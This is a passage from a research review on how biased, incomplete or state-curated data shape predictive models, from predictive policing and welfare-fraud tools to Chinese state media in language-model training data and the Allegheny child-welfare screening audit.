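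Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm again, this time assuming that officers would find 20 percent more crime wherever it sent them and adding those crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already flagged. Because the two runs differ only in the extra 20 percent, that assumption must explain the difference. Like the urn model described earlier, this is evidence about the algorithm and not about Oakland, because nobody measured how many more drug crimes the city's officers would have found.

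According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol objected that it does not predict drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thus conceded that drug records can reflect selective enforcement, but whether burglary or car theft records would give the same result remains open. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys offer an outside measure of it.

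Another objection is that the survey estimates place drug use where users live, although people also buy and use drugs elsewhere. Lum answers that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not selling. Because the estimates come from national data, they would also understate drug use in a neighbourhood whose residents use more drugs than similar people elsewhere. Still, it is hard to believe that such differences could account for a factor of 200.

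The assumption that patrols uncover more crime is easier to challenge, because patrols may also deter crime. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) summarises the field trials. In Pittsburgh, serious violent crime fell by 24 to 34 percent in the places the software flagged, and officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols. Patrols like these would add almost nothing to the records, so the feedback loop would hardly start. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no clear drop in crime. The loop is probably more realistic for drug possession, which officers often discover by stopping and searching people.

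PredPol's founders later ran their own study in Los Angeles. They found that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts chose where to patrol, according to The Markup (2021). However, if the analysts used the same police records as the software, both could be biased in the same direction, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

### Unreported crime in Bogotá

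Vendors also argue that their models learn mostly from crimes that victims report, and that these reports depend less on where officers patrol. But victims call the police much more often in some places than in others. Akpinar and colleagues tested whether this difference is enough to skew a model's predictions.

The chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, regularly asks about 10,000 residents whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they reported it. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13 percent in the district of Usaquén to 33 percent in Antonio Nariño and Usme. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime that matched the survey's crime rates for each of 19 districts. They then made a copy of the data and randomly removed crimes from it to represent those that went unreported, using each district's reporting rate.

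They trained a model similar to PredPol's on each copy. Every day each model chose 50 squares as hot spots, each one square kilometre, which together covered about 6 percent of the city. The model trained on all crimes gave each district about the right number. The model trained on reported crimes gave Usaquén only a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28 percent of crimes, it chose 26 percent too many hot spots.

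Victims in Usaquén reported crimes a little more than half as often as those in the average district, but the district lost four fifths of its hot spots. The cutoff probably explains most of this, because a square whose predicted crime falls by half may drop from 40th place to 200th and get no extra patrols. On average, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

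Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate to correct for underreporting gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong places. Suppose two squares in Usaquén each had eight recent crimes. At a reporting rate of 13 percent, the police would expect about one report from each. By chance, one square might have no reports and the other might have three. Dividing by 0.13 gives estimates of 0 and 23 crimes. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would require reliable reporting rates for every square, which are impossible to get in practice.

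The simulation may exaggerate this problem. To save computing time, the researchers shrank the population to a fortieth of its real size, which makes chance differences between squares larger. But they also assumed that everyone in a district reports crime at the same rate. If rates also vary between streets, dividing by the district's average would introduce further errors.

The test otherwise favored the model, because the simulated crimes followed nearly the same rules the model assumes. A simpler model based on moving averages gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to PredPol's method. The simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or reporting, and the survey records where victims live, which may not be where the crimes took place.

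The model's errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén, which lost the most, is one of Bogotá's wealthiest. The pattern may differ elsewhere and can be hard to predict. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims were most likely to report an assault when both they and the attacker were Black. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), a more recent simulation of policing in Baltimore, can't add much on this question because it applied a single reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which removes the differences in reporting that mattered in Bogotá.

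### Cost as a stand-in for illness

An accurate record can still make a poor training label. American health systems use commercial software to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used model, which predicted patients' costs. The records came from a health system, not a government, but agencies face the same choice of label whenever they know what they spent on people and not what those people needed. Medicare's risk scores, for example, also predict costs.

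The model predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One patient's care costs $10,000 a year, and the other's costs $8,000 because that patient struggles to get appointments. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will give the second patient lower priority.

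At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers measured the effect on the programme by replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A new model might not achieve all of that gain, because it would sometimes be wrong in predicting who is sick.

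The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias in a national dataset of more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth. It then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of costs and chronic conditions. They measured bias by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score. Chicago Booth reports that the new model reduced this gap by 86 percent, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* gives 84 percent. Unlike the policing studies, this test compared predictions with illnesses doctors had recorded in real patients.

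### Leaving out a feature

Changing the label is impossible when nobody can measure the outcome, as with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested their rule for dropping features, described earlier, on 25,918 felony arrests made in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models to predict whether the person would be arrested again. The simpler model used only age and the number of past arrests. The other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area.

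Because nobody knows who reoffended, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues simulated reoffending. They gave each person a chance of offending that depended on age, past arrests and area, and varied the assumed effect of area. The simple model was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, and the model with the extra feature was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

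They had firmer evidence in health care, where they could compare predictions with recorded illness. They used data released by Obermeyer and colleagues to train two models to predict future costs. One model used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described the patient's current health, which excluded past costs and demographic characteristics. They checked which model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

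The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size tested, and it selected more Black patients. Past spending helps a model predict future spending, but it also steers the model towards people who already have good access to care. To protect privacy, the experiment used a synthetic copy of the real records that preserves their statistical patterns. The measure of illness is also incomplete, because a disease usually has to be diagnosed before it counts.

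### The same questions in another state or year

A model can also fail in a new place even when the label means the same thing everywhere. *Retiring Adult* (Ding and colleagues, 2021) studied this and introduced Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks based on the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey data are not administrative data, but they are useful for comparison because every state gets the same questions and nobody's payment depends on the answers.

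One task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state and tested it on others, both its accuracy and its errors for different racial groups changed in ways that were hard to predict. They also trained models on answers from 2014 and tested them on later years. Even a fixed label can change meaning over time, since a worker who earned $49,000 in 2014 would soon have crossed the $50,000 line if their pay merely kept up with prices. In administrative data, differences in how offices detect and record things would add to these effects.

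### Predicting births from Dutch registers

The Netherlands has some of the world's most detailed registers, which record births very reliably. In 2024, researchers held a contest to see how well such data predict what happens to individual people. Entrants used information from 2020 or earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

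The register data covered about 5.9 million people and included their family, education, income, work and housing, as well as who their neighbours and colleagues were. The organisers left out medical records as too sensitive. The other dataset contained 1,382 people whose outcome was known. It came from the LISS panel, a survey that has followed Dutch households since 2007 and also asks about health, values, relationships and plans.

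Teams received the outcomes for about 70 percent of the people in each dataset and had to predict the rest. Each household was entirely in one of these two groups, so a model could not learn about one parent's child from the other parent. Forty-one teams entered 69 models based on the survey, and 12 teams entered 11 models based on the registers.

The contest scored models by *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of people predicted to have a new child who did have one. *Recall* is the share of people with a new child whom the model identified in advance. Counting correct predictions would have been a poor test because only 15 percent of the people in the registers had a new child. A model that predicts "no child" for everyone is right 85 percent of the time, and the best register model was right 87 percent of the time.

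F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect model has an F1 score of 1, and one that never correctly predicts a child scores 0. Suppose 150 out of 1,000 people have a child. The best register model would identify 96 of them and wrongly predict a child for about 79 others. Its recall is 96 / 150, or 64 percent, and its precision is 96 / 175, or 55 percent, which gives an F1 score of 0.59.

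| | Best register model | Best survey model |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | about 5.9 million | 1,382 |
| Share who had a new child | 15% | 22% |
| Precision | 55% | 91% |
| Recall | 64% | 66% |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

### Making the two scores comparable

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable because births were more common in the survey data, partly because of who stopped answering. The organisers knew the outcome for anyone who reported a new baby in 2021 and then left the panel, but they had to drop people who left without reporting one because they could not rule out a later birth. People without a new child were therefore more likely to be missing from the survey data, which is the kind of gap Meng's formula describes.

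A higher birth rate makes a high F1 score easier to reach. In a group where 22 percent had a child, the best register model's score would rise from 0.59 to 0.65 if it still identified 64 percent of the people who had a child and wrongly predicted a child for about 9 percent of the others.

Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for survey members, which lowered the birth rate in the survey's training data to 15 percent. The best survey model scored 0.68 when retrained on these data. When the researchers also lowered the test group's rate to 15 percent by removing some of the people who had a child, the score fell to 0.63. Because the test group was so small, the plausible range for that score is 0.56 to 0.69. The survey's lead over the registers had shrunk from 0.17 to 0.04, and the remaining lead could have been due to chance.

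A better test uses the same people for both models. Sivak and colleagues had both models predict births for the survey's test group and compared their *mean squared error*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a new child, 0 for none). A lower error means better predictions. The register model's error was 0.12 and the survey model's was 0.09. Predicting a 22 percent probability for everyone would have given 0.17. The difference between the models is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained when the researchers lowered the test group's birth rate to 15 percent.

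The survey model had one advantage in this test because it was trained on members of the same panel, while the register model was trained on the whole population. People who keep answering a survey for years may be unusual in ways that help a model trained on others like them.

### What the registers could not tell the models

LISS participants report whether they expect to have more children and, if so, how soon. A model that used only these answers scored 0.64, and most of the survey models that teams submitted did no better. When the researchers removed the answers and retrained the best model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Another strong model's score fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

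Dutch registers don't record these plans, because no office needs them to collect taxes or register addresses. A register can lack the fact that matters most for a prediction even if it covers everyone, every value is correct and its definitions stay the same.

The best register model scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's. Its score rose as the researchers added people, but the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000. Adding the register model's predictions as a feature still raised the score of one version of the survey model from 0.63 to 0.68. Part of this gain came from variables that the survey lacked, and part came from patterns that were only clear in data on millions of people.

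The best models in both parts of the contest used decision trees, as Rotterdam's had, rather than newer kinds of model. One register team followed the approach of life2vec, the earlier Danish model of life histories, which used a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that life2vec's training data covered six million Danes. Another team adapted Meta's language model Llama to read people's life histories as text. Both teams scored 0.57. The Llama team also included a decision-tree model's prediction in each text, and credited most of its score to that prediction.

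Today's language models might still do better. The Llama model was small even for 2024, and limited computing power on the secure system meant that each life history had to fit into about three pages. Liu and colleagues trained a model three times as large on a survey of about 65,000 Germans. It correctly predicted both the next event in a person's life and the age at which it happened 35 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for decision trees. Most of the advantage was in timing, since the model predicted the right event 62 percent of the time, against 58 percent for decision trees. Even a better model would lack information about intentions that nobody recorded.

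Chance also limits how well any model can do. Sivak and colleagues simulated how long couples take to conceive, how often pregnancies end in miscarriage and how often contraception fails. A model that knew everyone's age, partnership status and intentions would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register population, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The simulation assumes that people never change their plans. Illness, separation and job loss would lower the maximum score further, so it isn't clear how far better data could raise models' scores.

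### A clue from the future

The contest also revealed a risk from curation. Statistics Netherlands works out which unmarried people live together as couples partly by checking whether they later have a child together. If two housemates have a baby in 2021, the agency may go back and list them as a couple in 2020. A model trained on the revised file could then use the 2020 entry to "predict" the baby. It would do better in tests than in real use, when the births have not happened yet.

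The organisers had used a version of the household file from April 2021, so only births in the first months of that year could have affected it. At most 0.6 percent of the people in the test group had a child in those months. Without these people, the best register model's score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but one weaker model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Sivak and colleagues caution that couples may also have been easier to predict for other reasons. A file from 2024 could have caused a much larger problem, and to notice it, a developer would need to know when and how the agency revised the file.

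### Experiments nobody has run

None of these studies started with an accurate government register, falsified it in the way that payments or targets encourage, and measured how much worse a model became. The Bogotá study comes closest, but it used simulated crimes and looked only at missing reports. Dutch birth records would allow a more realistic test. Researchers could delete births in some towns and not others, retrain the best register model, and compare its predictions with the complete records. They could also vary which births they delete, to learn whether random gaps do less harm than gaps mostly affecting, say, recent migrants.

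The studies also end before an agency acts on a prediction. In the Dutch contest, models predicted who would have a child, but no agency used the predictions to make decisions about those people. Lum and Isaac could only simulate how the response to a prediction changes the next set of records.

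## Language models and text that governments write or control

Language models learn mostly from web pages, and governments write or control many of those pages. *State media*, which are news outlets that a government owns, runs or strongly influences, are the best-studied case of state-curated material changing what a language model writes. Although governments curate them, state media are not administrative data, because their purpose is to inform or persuade the public rather than to run a service.

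Some of the findings should also apply to official records and statistics, because web crawlers can copy a statistical release into a training dataset just as they copy a news article. Findings about tone apply less well, because data such as school attendance figures contain no praise.

### Scripted news in Chinese training data

China's Communist Party sometimes sends newspapers scripts to print. For the first of six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that appear to follow such scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched for the same wording in CulturaX, a public training dataset with 189 million Chinese-language web pages.

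A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of the articles. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above the cutoff. One judged that 86 percent of them involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent, matched. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. Among pages that named political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the name.

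For comparison, Chinese-language Wikipedia supplies 0.04 percent of the pages. Most of the matching pages reproduce only part of an article, often next to unrelated text, so the 1.64 percent is a share of pages, not words.

Of the matching pages, 12 percent came from a known government or news site. A developer who removed all those sites would still keep about 88 percent of the matching pages, and those pages might not show that a government wrote the text.

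### From training data to answers

Companies keep the training data of their commercial models secret, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words especially typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it continued almost exactly as the original did. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases. They completed typical phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often. A model is unlikely to guess ten words in a row, so the state text was probably in their training data.

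A model can memorise a phrase without changing its answers to political questions. To test whether the answers also change, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta trained on little Chinese text, and trained copies of it on up to 64,000 more documents. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers covering the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same English-language training in how to answer questions.

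GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a copy trained without the extra text. If the extra text had made no difference, each copy would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. Training on just 6,400 scripted articles raised that share to almost 80 percent. The other two kinds of text had a smaller effect in the same direction. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the copy trained on web pages said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

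One of the journal's reviewers objected that the experiment is unlike real training. A commercial model learns from an enormous mixture in which state text is a small part and often appears alongside neutral or critical text, whereas almost all the Chinese text used to train this small model was state text. Waight and colleagues concede that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. They also note that text used late in training tends to affect a model more, and these copies were trained on the state text late.

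The 80 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much state media shift a commercial model. The comparison of the three kinds of text is stronger evidence, because all three copies of the model were equally small and were trained on their documents equally late. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about the same events, so the scripts themselves must have contributed.

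### The same question in two languages

The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they asked each one the same questions in Chinese and in English. Because a model draws more on text in the language of the question, Chinese state media should affect its answers in Chinese more than those in English.

Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, all translated into one language so that the assistants could not tell which prompt each answer came from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language prompt more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance, for questions about other subjects. When language models judged the pairs, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, both made by Anthropic. The gap was wider for the larger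 model within each company.

The team found the same result with real users' questions, using 822 prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer websites. Half of a wider sample of the Chinese political prompts were requests for ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work. Some of the favourable wording may therefore end up in documents that people publish under their own names.

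The team also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language. The less free a country's press, the more favourable the models' answers about the country were in its own language compared with English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly less favourable in the local language.

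### Other explanations

Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even if no government controlled the press. But people everywhere tend to be proud of their country, so pride is less likely to explain all of the difference between countries. Countries with a controlled press also differ in many other ways, including how much their people write online. Waight and colleagues found no such pattern when they asked models about the United States or China in the languages of the same 37 countries, so answers in those languages are not simply more positive about everything.

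Part of the gap may come from the free countries, where news outlets that compete for readers may publish more negative stories, which would make a model more critical in those countries' languages. English is not a neutral standard either. The comparison shows that the answers differ, but not which is more accurate.

Companies also adjust their models after pretraining, and that work could vary by language. The researchers accept that each of their six studies could have a more innocent explanation, and that nobody has a commercial model trained without controlled media to compare. They argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. This seems right for China, where they traced the wording into the data, but for the other 37 countries they have only the correlation.

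A model's developer can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, answered more favourably about China than GPT-4o did on 99 percent of the prompts in both languages. China regulates its AI companies directly, so training data may not be the main cause of this difference.

### The 2026 repetition

The commercial models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026, the team repeated three of the studies on newer models for the project's website. The site's *Memorization Evidence* page covers ten of these models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer and larger models completed more of the state phrases than the older ones.

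Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. The team told only the new models to continue the text without comment. It also let them write up to 256 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 64 and counted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. These changes matter less when comparing state phrases with ordinary ones, since the team tested each model on both under the same rules. The new models again completed state phrases at least as often as ordinary ones.

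After two years of progress in AI, the gap between Chinese and English answers still appeared in every new model. Across countries, the correlation between press freedom and how much more favourable the answers were in the local language was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

### Independent outlets leave the web crawls

State media articles from other countries also appear in training datasets. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a large family of public training datasets. They define state media broadly enough to include the BBC. They labelled each outlet as controlled or independent, using a database that rates how much governments control what outlets publish.

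Controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the state media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. That looks like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36 to 0.19 percent of all English pages over the same period. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each group's share of all pages:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
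| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share grew slightly, while independent outlets almost disappeared. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages stayed about the same. In 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking the programs that collect training data.

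The controlled share also depends on which year's ratings are used. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, although the database had moved the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled only in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, but from 33 to 82 percent. An article from 2015 can change category because of a decision made ten years later, and category changes of this kind also affect administrative records.

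State media supply a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. They supply 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian ones, but only 0.2 percent of the Chinese ones. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from controlled outlets. State media also supply 6.8 percent of the Māori pages, all from independent broadcasters.

That last figure, from Li and colleagues, covers only pages on the outlets' own websites, while the 1.64 percent that Waight and colleagues found also includes copies elsewhere. If 12 percent of the matching pages in Waight and colleagues' dataset came from known government and news sites, those sites account for about 0.2 percent of all its Chinese pages. The close agreement with Li and colleagues' figure may be partly luck, since the datasets differ, but both results suggest that most state text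 reaches the data through copies.

State propaganda is difficult to filter out because other websites copy it. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe building a language model for 34 European languages and trying to keep Russian state propaganda out of it. They first excluded websites on lists of banned domains, but still found propaganda in the remaining text. They then sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics with keywords on geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, which held about 5 percent of the documents. This must also have removed independent Russian writing on the same subjects.

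### When a model looks things up

A model that searches for sources can pick up a government's claims without being trained on those claims. Li and colleagues tested this with four older language models and 720 questions about who owns disputed territories, such as Crimea. For each question, the models received related state media articles and had to choose between the countries that claim the territory.

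The answers differed more between languages when a question in Russian retrieved only articles from Russian outlets and a question in Ukrainian retrieved only articles from Ukrainian ones. The effect was strongest with articles that each country's outlets publish in English for foreign readers. Mixing articles from all the claimant countries made the answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia the most.

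Across both ways of choosing articles, state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and raised it in 2. The tests used Wikipedia as the standard for correct answers, so lower agreement isn't always an error. The result still matters for government data platforms, because an AI system that retrieves an unemployment rate from only one ministry will probably repeat that ministry's figure and definition, even if a survey gives a different rate.

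The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), an American think tank, reports that chatbots often link to state media because these outlets are free to read. Many large private publishers charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers.

### British government pages and tables

Most of the evidence on ordinary government information comes from the Open Data Institute, a British organisation that promotes the use of open data. In 2024 it tested whether language models had learned from the UK government's websites and from the statistical tables listed on its data portal, data.gov.uk.

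To study the government websites, the researchers used *machine unlearning*, a technique meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text. They tested models before and after unlearning on questions that citizens might ask. Majithia, in *Governments as data providers for AI*, gives the example of a single parent who wants to know how child benefit interacts with other help. The models made more false statements after unlearning the government pages, especially on niche subjects. This makes sense because newspapers and charities also explain common benefits, while an obscure allowance may appear only on the government's site.

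Unlearning is an imperfect substitute for training a new model without the pages. It can damage a model in other ways, so some of the new mistakes may be unrelated to the missing information. However, the larger effect on niche subjects suggests that the missing information did matter, because general damage would probably have affected common subjects just as much.

The tables gave nearly the opposite result. The researchers wrote prompts designed to make models reveal figures from their training data, but the models correctly gave a statistic from data.gov.uk in only five of 195 attempts, or 2.6 percent.

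The Open Data Institute blames the way governments publish tables for models' unreliable recall of government figures. Portals describe their datasets in a catalogue format that helps specialised software find them, but the crawlers that collect training data do not fully support that format. This is probably only part of the reason. Majithia notes that models could not reliably recall even figures that also appeared in secondary sources such as Guardian articles. Models memorise text better when they see it many times, and a single cell in a table may appear on only one or two pages. Making tables easier to crawl may therefore help less than letting models search them.

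No one seems to have published a repeat of either test on current models. Newer models might recall more, as they did with Chinese state phrases, and many can now search the web instead of relying on memory. But searching doesn't always lead them to the official source. In *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*, Simperl writes that AI agents avoid public repositories that are hard to use and take statistics from less reliable websites. Simperl is the institute's research director and was promoting its prototype of a national data library, so this claim is more informed opinion than measurement.

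### Whose vaccine schedule?

A small study in the supplement to the work on state media is the closest thing to a test of official facts across countries. Waight and colleagues collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries on the ages at which children should receive specific vaccine doses. They asked three models for each age in the country's main language and compared the answers with the national schedule.

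The models gave the American schedule between 65 and 78 percent of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages as the United States, so some of these answers were also right locally. Where the national recommendation differed, the models still gave the American age in 51 to 69 percent of cases.

Models did better on a country's recommendations when a larger share of its language's speakers lived there. Among recommendations that differed from the American ones, the researchers estimate that GPT-4o gave the correct national age about 8 percent of the time when 60 percent of a language's speakers lived in the country, and about 17 percent of the time when 98 percent did. The health ministry's text seems to have had some influence, though much less than American text.

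The questions did not name a country, so the models had to infer it from the language. A model could therefore have answered a question in Japanese with the American schedule even if it had learned Japan's perfectly. The study measures what answers a parent would get without specifying a country, which is useful, but it does not measure what the models had learned.

### Absorbed framing and missing figures

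A language model can reproduce a government's framing without having learned the facts that government publishes. Waight and colleagues suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that has little other text and few speakers abroad. Scripted news is plentiful and repetitive, while even an accurate table of school attendance by district usually contains little text and few repeated phrases.

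Some official statistics spread like scripted news. Newspapers and other websites repeat a headline figure such as the growth rate, often in the same words and without its definition. If the government has inflated the figure, as Martinez estimates autocracies do on average, a model is more likely to learn the false figure than the table that would help someone question it. This problem would be worse in a language spoken mostly in one country, because few outside sources would publish a different number.

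This is an inference from studies of news, websites and vaccine schedules. No published experiment appears to have added or altered official statistics in a language model's pretraining data and then measured its answers. Researchers could adapt the Llama experiment to do this by training one copy of a model on statistical releases with the correct figures and another on the same releases with some figures inflated, and varying how often each figure appears. Each answer could be marked right or wrong, unlike an opinion about China's leaders. The original experiment used a model small enough to fit on a single graphics processor, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

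## Audits of models deployed by public agencies

An auditor has to study a model that an agency has already built, often with access to only some of the files, whereas researchers running an experiment choose the records and the label.

Australia's Robodebt scheme did harm without learning from past cases, unlike the systems described below, which were trained on records. It took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back from anyone who then seemed to have earned too much to qualify for benefits. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and was out of work for the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) lists Robodebt among cases of algorithmic discrimination, and the OECD cites the official inquiry into it when warning about flawed data matching. Officials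 wrote the averaging rule themselves, so faulty training data can't explain the result.

| System | Records | Label | People scored | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, health and birth records | Removal from home within two years | Children in reports of neglect | In use |
| Rotterdam's welfare model | Past investigations | "Yes fraud" | Welfare recipients | Abandoned in 2021 |
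| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Past investigations | "Investigation worthy" | Welfare applicants | Abandoned after a 2023 pilot |
| Chicago's Strategic Subject List | Arrests and records of victims | Involvement in a shooting | People with arrest records | Ended in 2019 |

### Scoring reports of child neglect

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation if a report alleges abuse or severe neglect. For the other reports, which are the large majority, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Since August 2016, a model has given the screener and supervisor a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide.

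According to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024), the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 variables for each. The variables include earlier contact with child welfare, jail, juvenile probation and public mental health services. The second version left out some public benefits data because the data format had changed.

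Allegheny County's screening model predicts whether a court will order a child's removal from home within two years. The county DHS's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm", which is a different outcome. The label is negative when nobody notices that a child is suffering at home, and positive when a court removes a child who was safe.

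The first version also predicted whether someone would call the hotline about the child again. The county dropped this label because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, such as a hostile neighbour who keeps calling. Removal requires much stronger evidence than a phone call, but it still depends on what officials decide.

The label also depends on whom the county investigated in the past, because the developers trained the model on reports that had led to an investigation. As a useful precaution, the county hides the score from investigators and caseworkers so that it can't directly influence their removal decisions. But the score still affects which families they visit, and therefore which removals can appear in later training data.

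### One score for a whole household

The most detailed outside audit of the model's design is *The Devil is in the Details*, by Gerchick and colleagues, published by the American Civil Liberties Union. The county gave them the weights of the version it was using in July 2021 and anonymised records very similar to the training data.

The model gives each child a separate score from 1 to 20, and each score covers about 5 percent of the children in the developers' test data. A score of 20 places a child in the top 5 percent, but fewer than half of the children with that score are later removed.

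Screeners don't see each child's score. The software finds the highest score in the household, and if it is 18 or more and any child is under 16, it displays "high-risk protocol" and recommends an investigation. A supervisor can override this. In an example from the ACLU, a report concerns a five-year-old with a score of 5, whose siblings have scores of 10 and 18. The whole household is treated as high risk because one sibling has an 18.

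This rule makes larger families look riskier. Fifteen percent of children score from 18 to 20. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 15 percent of households with one child would be high risk, compared with 39 percent of households with three. The real difference must be smaller, since siblings share many records.

Black and non-Black children had similar scores when the auditors looked at each child separately, except at the very top and bottom of the scale. The household rule classified 33 percent of Black households as high risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Family size doesn't explain this gap, because Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size.

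Much of this gap comes from how the county combines the scores, which it could change without altering any record or retraining the model. One argument for the current rule is that the county has long required staff to assess every child in a report, so a sibling's high score is relevant to them.

### Old records that stay with a family

Many variables record whether a person was *ever* in a certain system. A parent who was once in the county jail keeps that mark permanently, even if the case ended without a conviction. These marks are more common among Black families:

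| Someone in the household was ever in | Reports about Black households | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| County jail | 65% | 40% |
| A public benefits programme | 97% | 80% |

Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without these variables. Its score on the ranking measure used in the Boston hospital study, where random guessing gives 0.5, fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so the variables had barely improved the model's ranking.

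Removing the "ever" variables did little to reduce the racial gap either. In reports that listed five or more people, the model recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Without those variables, the gap fell from 17.4 to 15.6 points. The remaining variables probably contain much of the same information, since a family with a jail record often has other records too. Deleting a few objectionable columns may therefore reduce the model's ranking performance only slightly, but it won't fix the model. The ranking measure also reflects only past removals of children from their homes, so it can't be used to determine whether the variables help find children in danger.

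The auditors also found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator was marked as having used public mental health or addiction services. Those with the mark scored up to three points higher. Families who pay for private treatment would not get the mark, an example of the uneven service records described earlier.

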